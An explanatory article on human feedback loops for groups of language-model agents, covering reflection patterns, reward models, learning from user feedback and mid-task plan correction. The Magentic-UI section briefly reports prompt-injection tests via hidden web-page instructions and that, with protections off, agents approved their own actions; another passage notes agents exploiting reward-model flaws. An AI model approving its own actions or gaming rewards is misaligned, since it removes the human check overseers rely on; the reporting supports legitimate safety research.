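# Human Feedback Loops in Groups of Language-Model Agents

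## What a human feedback loop is and how it works in a group of agents

A human feedback loop is a cycle in which people judge the work of AI agents and the judgement changes what the agents do next. People may rate a reply, correct a plan, edit a message or answer a question. The change may last only for the current task, or it may persist through the agents' memory, instructions or further training.

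An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, usually with a memory and tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model, which does the reasoning, and a harness, which consists of the workflows, memory, skills, tools and control code around the model. A person's comment can change either part.

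A multi-agent system, or group of agents, consists of several agents with separate roles or instructions that exchange messages to do one task. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, one agent plans the search and creates others that look for information in parallel. The agent that divides the task and assigns the parts is called the orchestrator. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the other agents do nothing until the orchestrator gives them a subtask. As a group works, it produces a trace, which is the record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

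In the tests behind Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, groups of agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as a single agent on an equivalent task, because agents duplicate context, send each other coordination messages and summarise results for handoffs. Much of that extra text also ends up in the trace, where a person has to search through it to find what went wrong. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. Even so, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, inside institutions that assume oversight at human speed is enough.

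### A report without the refunds

Suppose a company asks a group of three agents which product lines lost money last quarter. A planner, acting as orchestrator, asks a database agent for each line's net revenue and costs, then asks an analyst to subtract the costs from the revenue and write the report. This kind of division of labour is common. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes many systems that separate planning from execution, or that pair an agent that writes code with one that checks it.

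The database agent adds up the sales and leaves out the refunds. Headphones brought in $500,000 and cost $460,000, so the analyst reports a profit of $40,000. But customers returned $70,000 worth of headphones, so the line lost $30,000. The report names desk lamps as the only product that lost money. A reviewer from the finance department remembers the returns and marks the report wrong. A reviewer is any person who judges agents' work.

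The query ran, the analyst's arithmetic was right and the report answered the question, so nothing in the group's own work pointed to an error. Errors in finished work that the visible checks do not reveal are called silent defects.

### Self-reflection, cross-reflection and human reflection

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 reusable designs for agents, collected from a review of the literature and of existing products. Three of them concern reflection, which in the catalogue means going back over a plan and the reasoning behind it to improve them.

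In self-reflection, the agent does this alone. It works back through its steps, looks for an intermediate result that caused errors in later steps, and adjusts the plan. This saves time by not consulting anyone else, but it depends on how well the agent judges its own output. A database agent that took "net revenue" to mean total sales may well reread its query and find nothing wrong.

In cross-reflection, another agent or model reads the logged output and reasoning and suggests refinements, over several rounds if necessary. A second agent might ask about the missing refunds, or it might share the first agent's misunderstanding. The drawbacks listed in the catalogue include dependence on the quality of the reflecting agent and the difficulty of deciding who is accountable when its advice leads to harm.

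In human reflection, a person gives feedback on an agent's plan. The user states a goal and any constraints, and the agent drafts a plan made of intermediate steps. Either the user or an outside expert who can tell whether the plan is feasible and useful then reads it, along with the log of the reasoning behind it. This reader comments on particular steps, saying which to update or replace. The agent revises the plan and shows it again until the person approves it. Other agents and tools carry out the steps only after that approval.

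Liu and colleagues say this design aligns the agent with human preferences, because people tell it directly what they want, and makes it contestable, because a person who sees abnormal behaviour can challenge it at once. They also expect the agent's plans to better fit a user's needs and level of understanding. They list four drawbacks. People may give the agent a skewed picture of the world, or comments too short or ambiguous to act on. Agents have a limited grasp of human emotions and experience. Each round of comments also takes time and may cost money.

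These are design arguments, and the catalogue acknowledges that most of the benefits and drawbacks still need to be quantified. Its three examples of human reflection in use are a robot that takes human help in recognising objects, a system in which users and agents argue over a decision, and a recommender that follows a user's changing interests. As the catalogue describes them, none has agents that divide a job among themselves the way the planner, database agent and analyst do.

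The design also misses mistakes made after someone reviews the plan. The planner correctly asked for net revenue, so an accountant would have approved the plan, and the database agent would still have written the wrong query. To catch the missing refunds, a person also has to check the execution or the result.

### Two meanings of "human reflection"

The phrase can also mislead, because both a person and an agent reflect in the loop. The person reads the agents' plan or report, compares it with what they know, and forms a view. An agent then works out what the person's comment implies and revises the work. Liu and colleagues name the pattern after the person's reflection. Wang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean the system's ability to evaluate its past outputs, find errors and adjust. Human feedback is one of several things that can drive this process.

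He and colleagues write the agent's half, for a comment on a whole plan, as

P′ = planner(P₀, Δ)

where P₀ is the current plan, Δ is the text of the person's comment and P′ is the revised plan. The planner has only the old plan and the comment to work from. Whatever the reviewer knew and did not write down is missing from Δ.

So the loop can fail in either half. The finance reviewer might overlook the problem, which leaves the agent with nothing to act on. Or the reviewer might write "the headphones figure is off", and the agent might correct only that figure while every other product line still lacks its refunds. A clearer display of the agents' work helps with oversight but does little to prevent the misreading. Preventing that takes a fuller comment or a planner that asks what the comment means.

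### Kinds of feedback

How much an agent can learn from a judgement depends on the judgement's form. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four types of judgement, and the finance reviewer could have given any of them.

| Type | What the reviewer does | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Marks the report wrong, gives it two stars out of five, or prefers another version | Easy to collect in large amounts | Little information about what to fix |
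| Corrective | Changes the headphones figure from a $40,000 profit to a $30,000 loss | A clear signal | More effort for the person |
| Guidance | Writes "subtract refunds before reporting revenue", or demonstrates a correct query | Can convey complex goals, even before work starts | The person has to specify the goal clearly |
| Implicit | Discards the report and opens the refunds table | No extra effort for the person | Ambiguous, since the reviewer may have opened the table for another reason |

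Crowdworkers, people paid through an online platform to do small tasks, supply evaluative feedback in bulk. Developers can use it to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output.

Feedback also varies in granularity, independently of its type. A coarse judgement covers the entire output, while a fine-grained one picks out a sentence, a block of code or a single action. Zou and colleagues note that coarse feedback is simpler for the user but obscures specific errors. This is a bigger problem in a group than with one agent, because a reviewer who only marks the output wrong doesn't show which agent made the error. A note attached to the database agent's query would show this, but only a reviewer who had opened the trace and could read the query could write it.

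Feedback also differs in when it arrives. Before the task starts, a person can set goals and constraints to prevent serious mistakes, but has to think of those mistakes in advance. During the task, a comment can still change the outcome if the system notifies the person in time and can be interrupted. An agent can also stop and hand a question to a person, which researchers call deferral. After the task, feedback interrupts nobody and is easy to gather for later training, but it comes too late for the finished work. The finance reviewer's verdict was evaluative, coarse and late, so it was among the easiest kinds of feedback to give and the hardest to use.

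This is also the kind of feedback people typically give. Zou and colleagues contrast "lazy" users, who offer a rating or a yes or no, with "informative" ones, who demonstrate, refine or take over part of the task. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback, and some of that feedback consisted of remarks such as "wrong". These were conversations with a single chat agent. In a group of agents, much of the work happens out of the user's sight, so there is little reason to expect fuller comments unless people are given a better way to see what happened.

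### Feedback from the environment and from other agents

*Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the field, lists the environment, other agents and humans as sources of feedback. It adds that some simulated societies of agents get no feedback.

Feedback from the environment is whatever comes back when an agent acts, such as an error message, a failed test, or a changed state in a game. It is fast, and it needs no person to judge each attempt. But Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of self-improving agents that it can reveal only the failures that the tests and rules cover. If the database agent had misspelled a table name, the database would have returned an error and the agent could have fixed it within seconds. A query that leaves out refunds is still valid, so it produces no error.

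Other agents can judge things that no test covers, such as whether a report is clear or an argument holds together, and they can do so at a scale that people cannot match. But Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, warn that agents negotiating with one another may converge on a wrong consensus, and that models acting as judges favour answers because of their position or length. The survey also notes that human feedback often needs experts to monitor and adjust continuously, which is impractical when resources are limited or the system must work in real time, and that it can carry gender, racial and cultural bias into training data.

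The finance reviewer contributes two facts that none of the agents used: customers returned a lot of headphones, and the company counts returns against revenue. It makes sense to reserve human review for judgements of that kind and let the database catch misspelled table names. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) similarly argues that signals from other agents or from intermediate results can improve a plan without repeatedly questioning the user.

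In experiments, researchers often replace the person with a simulated human, a language model that plays the person's part. In *IDRBench* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, such a model has private information about what the user wants and answers in the user's place. *IDRBench* reports that 97.91% of the answers clarified preferences, as counted by another model. The ChatGPT conversations suggest that real users are far less forthcoming. Results from simulated humans are therefore much better evidence of how agents use good feedback than of whether they would receive it from real users.

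### Show, judge, attribute, change, check

Between the headphones report and a better one next quarter, the loop has to pass through five stages.

The group, or the software around it, first has to show the reviewer its work. He et al. distinguish supervision of outcomes, where a person sees only the final answer, from supervision of the process, where the person also sees the subtasks, how they depend on one another and what each agent produced. The finance reviewer can tell from the report alone that the headphones figure looks too high, but needs the trace to see that a revenue query never reads the refunds table.

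Next the reviewer has to judge the report, which takes knowledge, time and attention. A reviewer who had not heard about the returns would probably have approved it.

The judgement covers the whole result, so someone then has to attribute it to a particular agent and step. The analyst wrote the incorrect sentence, but it worked correctly from bad numbers, and the planner had asked for the right thing. The fault was in the database agent's query. A person can trace this by hand in a group of three agents, and researchers have built automatic methods for larger groups.

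After that something has to change. Liu and colleagues give a general form for the step in their survey of self-improving agents:

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, I is the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications, and k is the version number. The important choice is X. If X is the report, the feedback fixes that report, but the same mistake recurs next quarter. If X is the database agent's memory or instructions, or the parameters of its model, the correction can carry over to later tasks.

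Finally, someone has to check that the change worked. Suppose the group had skipped attribution and passed the comment "you forgot the refunds" to every agent. The database agent and the analyst would each subtract the $70,000 in refunds from headphone revenue, and the new report would show a loss of $100,000 instead of the true $30,000. Headphones would appear among the loss-makers, as the reviewer expected, so someone who only glanced at the list would miss the error. Comparing the new figure with the company's accounts would reveal the double subtraction, and running the same query on an earlier quarter would show whether the database agent's correction works beyond this one report.

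## How crowdworkers' ratings train dialogue agents

A single rating of "wrong" gives an agent very little information, but a developer can collect thousands of such ratings and train on them. Crowdworkers have mainly rated dialogue agents, so almost all of the evidence concerns one agent talking to one person rather than a group of agents dividing up a task.

### From a worker's choice to a score

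*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at Anthropic. Crowdworkers typed requests into a chat window and saw two replies to each. They chose the more helpful and honest reply, indicated how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

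The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a reply rated much better counted the same as one rated somewhat better. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers vetted them by reading their side of the conversations, guessing that workers who wrote well would also judge well.

The next step is to turn choices into scores. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

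P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 0.5. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives 0.73.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probabilities to the workers' choices. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the worker's choice. If the worker chose A in the example, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the worker chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no worker has seen.

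This formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73, so a high score shows only that workers would probably choose a reply over a lower-scoring one, not that the reply is correct. If workers compared two versions of the headphones report that both left out the refunds, they might well choose the better-written one. The reward model would then learn to favour good writing but not to penalise the omission.

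### From a score to different behaviour

The reward model then takes the workers' place. The agent writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Bai and colleagues used the total reward

r = r(PM) − λ · D(KL)

where r(PM) is the reward model's score and D(KL), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's replies have drifted from those of the model it started as. The second term discourages the agent from changing too much in pursuit of a high score. In this case it hardly mattered. The researchers set λ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

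The agent trained on about 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model. Each worker's choice slightly changes the reward model, which in turn changes the agent's replies to these prompts, including the ones written by the language model.

A reward model has flaws that an agent can learn to exploit. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions became less reliable at high scores, where it had few training examples. So they repeated the whole process roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, workers talked to the latest agents, and the team used the new comparisons in training a new reward model and a new agent. To separate the effect of fresher data from that of more data, the team trained two agents on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. Crowdworkers preferred the agent whose data included comparisons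 of later agents' replies.

The improvement also made the agents' replies harder to judge. The final reward model correctly predicted workers' choices in 74% of comparisons from the first agents but only 67% of those from the latest ones. The feedback loop is still complete, because people judge the changed agent at the end. Attribution is easy in such a loop because the worker judges one reply at a time and one model writes it.

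### Ratings, comments and corrections

Choosing between two replies is quick, but the choice doesn't record the reason for it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) tested whether more detailed feedback works better. They paid crowdworkers to ask internet-connected agents for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau. The worker marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, the worker described what was wrong, chose whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the search results or something else, and supplied a better query, a relevant passage or a better reply, respectively.

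The researchers used this feedback to retrain two agents, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about 3 billion parameters. Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained agents and marked the replies that had no faults.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary ratings, with the best method tested | 37.8% | 55.5% |
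| Written corrections of the reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections of individual steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Binary ratings and corrections of steps | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Written corrections worked better than binary ratings for BlenderBot 2 but worse for SeeKeR, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback is better in general. For both agents, correcting the faulty step worked better than correcting the final reply. The gain was larger for SeeKeR, which writes out the relevant knowledge before replying. SeeKeR's separate search, reading and writing steps somewhat resemble the work of the database agent and the analyst. This result is therefore among the more relevant evidence for groups, although the steps form a fixed pipeline, with no negotiation or independent planning.

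Training on free-text comments gave poor results, possibly because of the training method. The researchers trained the agents to generate the text of the comments, marked to distinguish it from ordinary replies. An agent trained this way learns what people complain about, which is different from learning to fix it. The raters were paid to give every kind of feedback, and Xu, Ung and colleagues warn that asking ordinary users for so much detail might discourage them from using the system.

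Developers now train on comments differently because newer models can read a comment and act on it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) took faulty maths solutions in which human annotators had located the errors. A simulated user pointed to the step that seemed wrong, without saying how to fix it, and a model revised the solution. Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

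*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared three kinds of feedback for training a model to solve problems. A step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning beat a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points and a reference solution by 5.27. The critic was another model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would supply such detailed criticism. Together with the 2022 experiment, the result suggests that a reviewer with limited time should say where the work went wrong before writing out the right answer.

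### Learning from ordinary users' conversations

Crowdworkers are expensive, and their requests may differ from those of real users, so researchers have recently looked for judgements in users' ordinary messages. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Jin and colleagues estimated that 26.5% of all WildChat messages retry a request with some feedback. Both studies found feedback much more often than the 4% of conversations mentioned earlier, probably because their classifiers also count messages that only refine or clarify a request.

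*WildReward* sorts the usable reactions into four grades, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trains a reward model on them. The model learns from individual replies rather than pairs, so it doesn't use Bradley-Terry. It estimates the chances that a reply deserves more than grade 1, more than grade 2 and more than grade 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those chances. For example, chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 2.5. On standard tests, the reward models were comparable to ones trained on people's paired preferences, with better results on some tests of factual accuracy and worse on others.

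Even a very small share of bad labels did damage, however. In a dataset of about 186,000 examples, Peng and colleagues found 572 in which users complained after ChatGPT had rightly refused a harmful request. After the labels on these examples were corrected, the smaller reward model favoured the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%.

Jin and colleagues turned users' comments into training data in another way. A model revised the reply that the user had objected to, and training then favoured the revision over the original. In a test of user satisfaction scored by an AI judge, this raised the trained model's win rate by only 2.5 points when the researchers used all the revisions, and by 23.4 points when they first used reward models to filter out poor ones. In a smaller check, ten human participants preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72.6% of comparisons.

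It is also possible to skip both the rating and the rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely each token of its earlier reply would have been. Each token i then gets the value

A(i) = log [ P(token i, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token i, given the conversation alone) ]

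If a user asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint makes the extra words less likely. A token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 gets a value of about −1.6, and training makes it rarer. Tokens that become more likely get positive values. Training on 14,000 real conversations produced mostly modest gains. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, while a 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts.

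Others doubt that users' comments are worth using. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of complaints helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was also unreliable, because some users in a dataset from a site where people test models praised a model to encourage it to carry out a harmful request.

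Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026) blame much of the disappointment on the judges. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's comment. In real conversations, the comment raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They then showed an AI judge both revisions, but not the comment, in the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault. The judge chose the fixed version in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's, though it could also declare a tie.

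The figures for fixed faults need some caution because another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the user's comment. This test favours revisions written with the comment in view. The judging model agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much better, at 0.81, on replies in which the researchers had planted the error. Comments also helped on those replies, raising the small model's success from 42.7% to 77.9%, but a model had written those comments.

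Liu, Zhang and Choi's own data fit this explanation. They used a reward model to compare replies that a strong model wrote after seeing the user's complaint with replies it wrote from scratch. The informed replies won 48% of the time when the reward model could see the complaint, and 19% when it could not. Users' comments are noisy, but a developer who relies on an AI judge to find out whether those comments helped may throw away good feedback. Such a judge would lack the finance reviewer's knowledge of the returns, for example.

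### Dividing one rating among the turns of a dialogue

Many people give no feedback until a conversation is over, and then only a single score. To train on it, a developer has to decide which turns earned it. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) hands this job to a language model. The model receives the transcript and the final score, and assigns each of one speaker's turns a positive, negative or zero value. The values have to add up to the final score:

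r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = R

A score of 4 might be split into +5 for a thoughtful question, −1 for an interruption and 0 for "mhm". A second version of the method also gives the model written descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice at each turn.

The scores came from 1,656 recorded two-person video calls, after which the participants rated how positive they had felt. The calls averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. The researchers trained a small reward model on the turn values, then used it to train Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to write replies. Crowdworkers compared these replies with those of models trained by other methods and picked the best on each of nine criteria.

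The version with facial and vocal cues did better than untrained Llama 2 on most criteria. Workers picked its reply as the most interesting 21.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the untrained model. When asked which model they would talk to again, 21.3% chose the version with cues and 16.3% chose the untrained model. An older method that used hand-written rules to interpret facial expressions did slightly better on that last question, at 23.3%. The new method's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to write those rules.

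It is less clear that the language model credits the right turns. The small reward model's turn values added up to the true score far more accurately than those of earlier methods, but a score can be divided in many ways that give the same total. A better test is whether turns that visibly pleased the listener received higher values. With the transcript alone, they did not (the difference was −0.001). Including the listener's reactions raised the difference to 0.012, still well below the 0.087 listed for humans. Small changes in the prompt's wording can also change the split, and the researchers ran each training procedure only once.

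The ratings also described how people felt about another person, so it is not yet known how well the method works for ratings of agents. In a group of agents, the score has to be divided among agents as well as turns, and most of the agents never speak to the rater.

### Ratings of agents that reflect

Crowdworkers can also judge whether an agent's reflection improves its behaviour. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. Every character kept a record of its observations. When enough important events had accumulated, the model performed a reflection step, in which it drew broader conclusions from them and stored these for later use.

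One hundred human evaluators looked at recordings of a character's life and ranked answers to interview questions by how believable they were. Some answers came from the complete agent and others from versions with parts removed. On a scale that works much like chess ratings, the complete agent scored 29.89 and the version without reflection scored 26.88. The characters talked to each other and made plans together, but the evaluators judged the answers of individual characters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the group worked together.

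These ratings measured the effect of reflection but did not change how the characters reflected. To create a feedback loop, researchers would have to train the reflection step on the ratings and then ask people to judge the new version.

Few experiments have used crowdworkers' ratings of dialogue agents to train a model to review earlier work. Xu, Ung and colleagues came close when they trained an agent's intermediate search steps on workers' corrections, but those steps only gather information. In Jin and colleagues' method, a model reconsiders its own reply in light of a user's comment, but the training improves the replies, not the model's ability to reconsider them.

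### Disagreement among raters

All of these methods are limited by the weaknesses of their raters. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is an honest difference of opinion about which of two decent replies is better, but some comes from workers not checking the replies. For example, they often preferred replies with web links, even when the links did not work.

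Crowdworkers also disagree with ordinary users. Meta put its dialogue agent BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where visitors could give each message a thumbs up or down. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the visitors' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The two figures are hard to compare because the crowdworkers' verdict counted as a dislike if even one of the three disliked the message.

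Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, examined more of this data and took the majority view of three crowdworkers instead. Of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, the crowdworkers rated 53% as good. That doesn't settle who was right, since the users knew what they had wanted and the crowdworkers had to guess.

The same team trained reward models on users' reactions and on crowdworkers' ratings. A model trained on about 94,000 user reactions was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on only about 23,000 crowdworker ratings of messages was 88.8% accurate. Combining the two, after removing unreliable users, raised accuracy to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the crowdworkers, because the correct answers in the test also came from crowdworkers. Training a small version of the agent directly on users' thumbs-up and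 thumbs-down reactions helped little, but training a reward model on the combined ratings and using it to label the rest of the conversations worked well. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of the final agent's replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original.

Some users mislead the agent on purpose, so it is worth keeping track of who gave each rating. *BlenderBot 3* reports a test in which half of the simulated contributors were trolls who gave false labels. Ordinary training led to an error rate of 31%. The rate fell to 12% when the training method removed suspicious examples and took into account how trustworthy each person's other labels were. When everyone was honest, this filtering raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

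The number of raters also matters. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten users who supplied about the same amount of data, and Peng and colleagues also found that data from more users produced a better reward model when the size of the dataset was fixed. Both results cast some doubt on Bai and colleagues' reliance on 20 workers for most of their data, although those workers were vetted and the ordinary users were not.

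A newer problem is that a crowdworker may ask a language model for the answer. Bai and colleagues collected their ratings before ChatGPT existed, but Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, took several precautions in a study where workers compared two agents' replies. Workers had to promise not to use language models, and the website blocked copying and pasting. They also had to solve a trivial version of a river-crossing riddle, because models of the time tended to recite the solution to the original. Williams then ran the workers' messages through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, and discarded all data from anyone who scored above 25%.

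This removed about 13% of the data. The share of workers who cheated may differ, since Williams acknowledges that GPTZero makes many errors, and a worker could write every message personally and still ask a model which reply to choose. More recent measurements for this kind of work are hard to find, and a riddle designed to fool 2024 models is unlikely to stop anyone using a 2026 model. If workers copied their ratings from a language model, the agent would be trained on that model's preferences while the developer believed the ratings came from people.

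## Correcting a group's plan and messages during a task

A person can correct a group of agents during a task, whereas training on ratings comes too late to help with the task that was rated. The person can change the group's plan, the messages its agents exchange, or the output of one stage before the next begins. These corrections change the text the models read next but not the models themselves, so the result depends on which agent receives the correction and which steps the group then repeats.

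Suppose the company in the headphones report also sells speakers. Speakers brought in $300,000 and cost $290,000, and customers returned $25,000 worth of them, so the line lost $15,000, but the report shows a $10,000 profit. The finance reviewer remembers only the headphones and tells the analyst to subtract $70,000 from that line. The analyst does this but leaves the speakers alone, because the table it received from the database agent contains no refunds. If the reviewer instead changes the database query to subtract refunds, and the group reruns the query and everything after it, both lines will be correct.

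| Product line | First report | After a comment to the analyst | After editing the query and rerunning later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | $40,000 profit | $30,000 loss | $30,000 loss |
| Speakers | $10,000 profit | $10,000 profit | $15,000 loss |

Editing the query doesn't require the reviewer to know any refund totals. It does require finding the query and understanding it.

### Reviewing the plan and taking over the work

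*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft Research in which the user is one more member of the group. An orchestrator directs a web-browsing agent, a coding agent and a file-handling agent, and can also assign a step to the user.

If the user's request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then shows a plan in plain-language steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can rewrite the steps directly or type a comment. As in human reflection, the orchestrator revises the plan until the user accepts it. Correcting a misunderstanding takes the least work at this stage because nothing has to be rerun.

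But a plan shows only part of what will happen. On three of the researchers' four benchmarks, the median plan had just two steps, and an agent can take many actions within a step. In the headphones case, a reviewer who suspected trouble could add "subtract refunds" to the database step, but anyone else would probably accept the plan unchanged.

Once work begins, the user sees a description of each action and a live view of the browser. The user can pause the group, send a message to change the remaining steps, or take over the browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. The agents then continue from the page as the user left it, and the interface reminds the user to tell them what changed. If the orchestrator determines that the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one and requests approval again.

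Magentic-UI also requires approval before consequential actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval and scrolling never does, while a separate language model decides whether a particular click needs it. The user can only approve or reject the action. Rejecting it stops a mistake but gives the agents no guidance on what to do instead, and four of the 12 people who tried the system asked for a third option.

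Approval also has to come from a person. In a test of 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages, none succeeded against the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, they got the agents to log into Magentic-UI's interface and approve their own actions.

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of human help by using simulated humans on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the absolute scores are out of date. They completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated human that had a human-written solution plan for each question. The agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated human also commented on plans beforehand and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents produced none. The gain therefore reflects both better guidance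 and supplied answers, and few real users have a written solution. A simulated human without the solutions, but running on a stronger model than the agents, raised the score to 42.6%.

The 12 real participants spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They often edited plans before starting, mostly to add preferences. Four said the agents followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that the agents didn't adopt their changes. One complained that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". The study didn't measure whether editing improved the results. People also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people using Magentic-UI missed small but important errors.

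### Commenting on a whole plan or part of it

A two-step list is easy to read but doesn't show how the agents depend on one another. AMBIPOM, a system built by He and colleagues, draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask, with its agent, inputs and outputs, and arrows show which results feed into which subtasks. The user can run one box or the whole plan, and can open a box's log after it has run.

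There are several ways to change the graph. A comment on the whole plan makes the planner rewrite all of it. The user can also select some boxes and comment on those alone, in which case the new plan is

P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀)

Here S₀ is the selected part, Δ is the comment, P₀ \ S₀ is the rest of the old plan, and ⊕ means fitting the rewritten part back into it. The user can edit boxes and arrows by hand or ask a model to split or merge boxes.

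Thirteen people from an industrial research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily, each repaired eight faulty plans. They had every tool for four of the plans, and only whole-plan comments and basic hand edits for the other four. The extra tools reduced the effort that participants reported for editing the graph from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but didn't improve the results. Participants reached the right answer in 33 of 52 tasks (63.5%) with the full set and 37 of 52 (71.2%) with the basic one, a difference that could be due to chance. Tasks took an average of just over eight minutes with either set.

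He and colleagues explain participants' choices as a trade-off between effort, control and risk. Editing by hand gave the most control but took the most work. Nobody named it as their favourite, though people relied on it for small repairs. Commenting on the whole plan took little work, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that the planner would wreck parts that were already right. Having a model split or merge boxes fell in between. Most people combined these methods by making a large change with a comment, repairing the details by hand and running the plan again.

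Participants tended to put the effort they saved on writing into checking, but they checked less as they tired. Early in a session they recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later they often accepted answers that looked plausible. This is a problem for a group that repeatedly asks its reviewer to approve revised plans.

The researchers tested the risk separately, without human participants. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them to produce 1,150 faulty ones, and gave the planner a written instruction to undo each piece of damage. They also ran the repaired plans for maths problems and checked the answers.

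| Repair needed | Right answers after a comment on the whole plan | Right answers after a comment on the selected part |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a subtask | 86% | 90% |
| Give a subtask to another agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge consecutive subtasks | 86% | 86% |
| Add a missing subtask | 86% | 13% |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 76% | 2% |
| Average | 84% | 55% |

Comments on a selected part worked well for rewording and very badly for some changes to the plan's structure. One reason is that the planner received only the selected boxes. Showing it the whole plan raised the average to 66%, still well below the result for whole-plan comments. Letting it also change how the selected part connected to the rest lowered the average to 51%.

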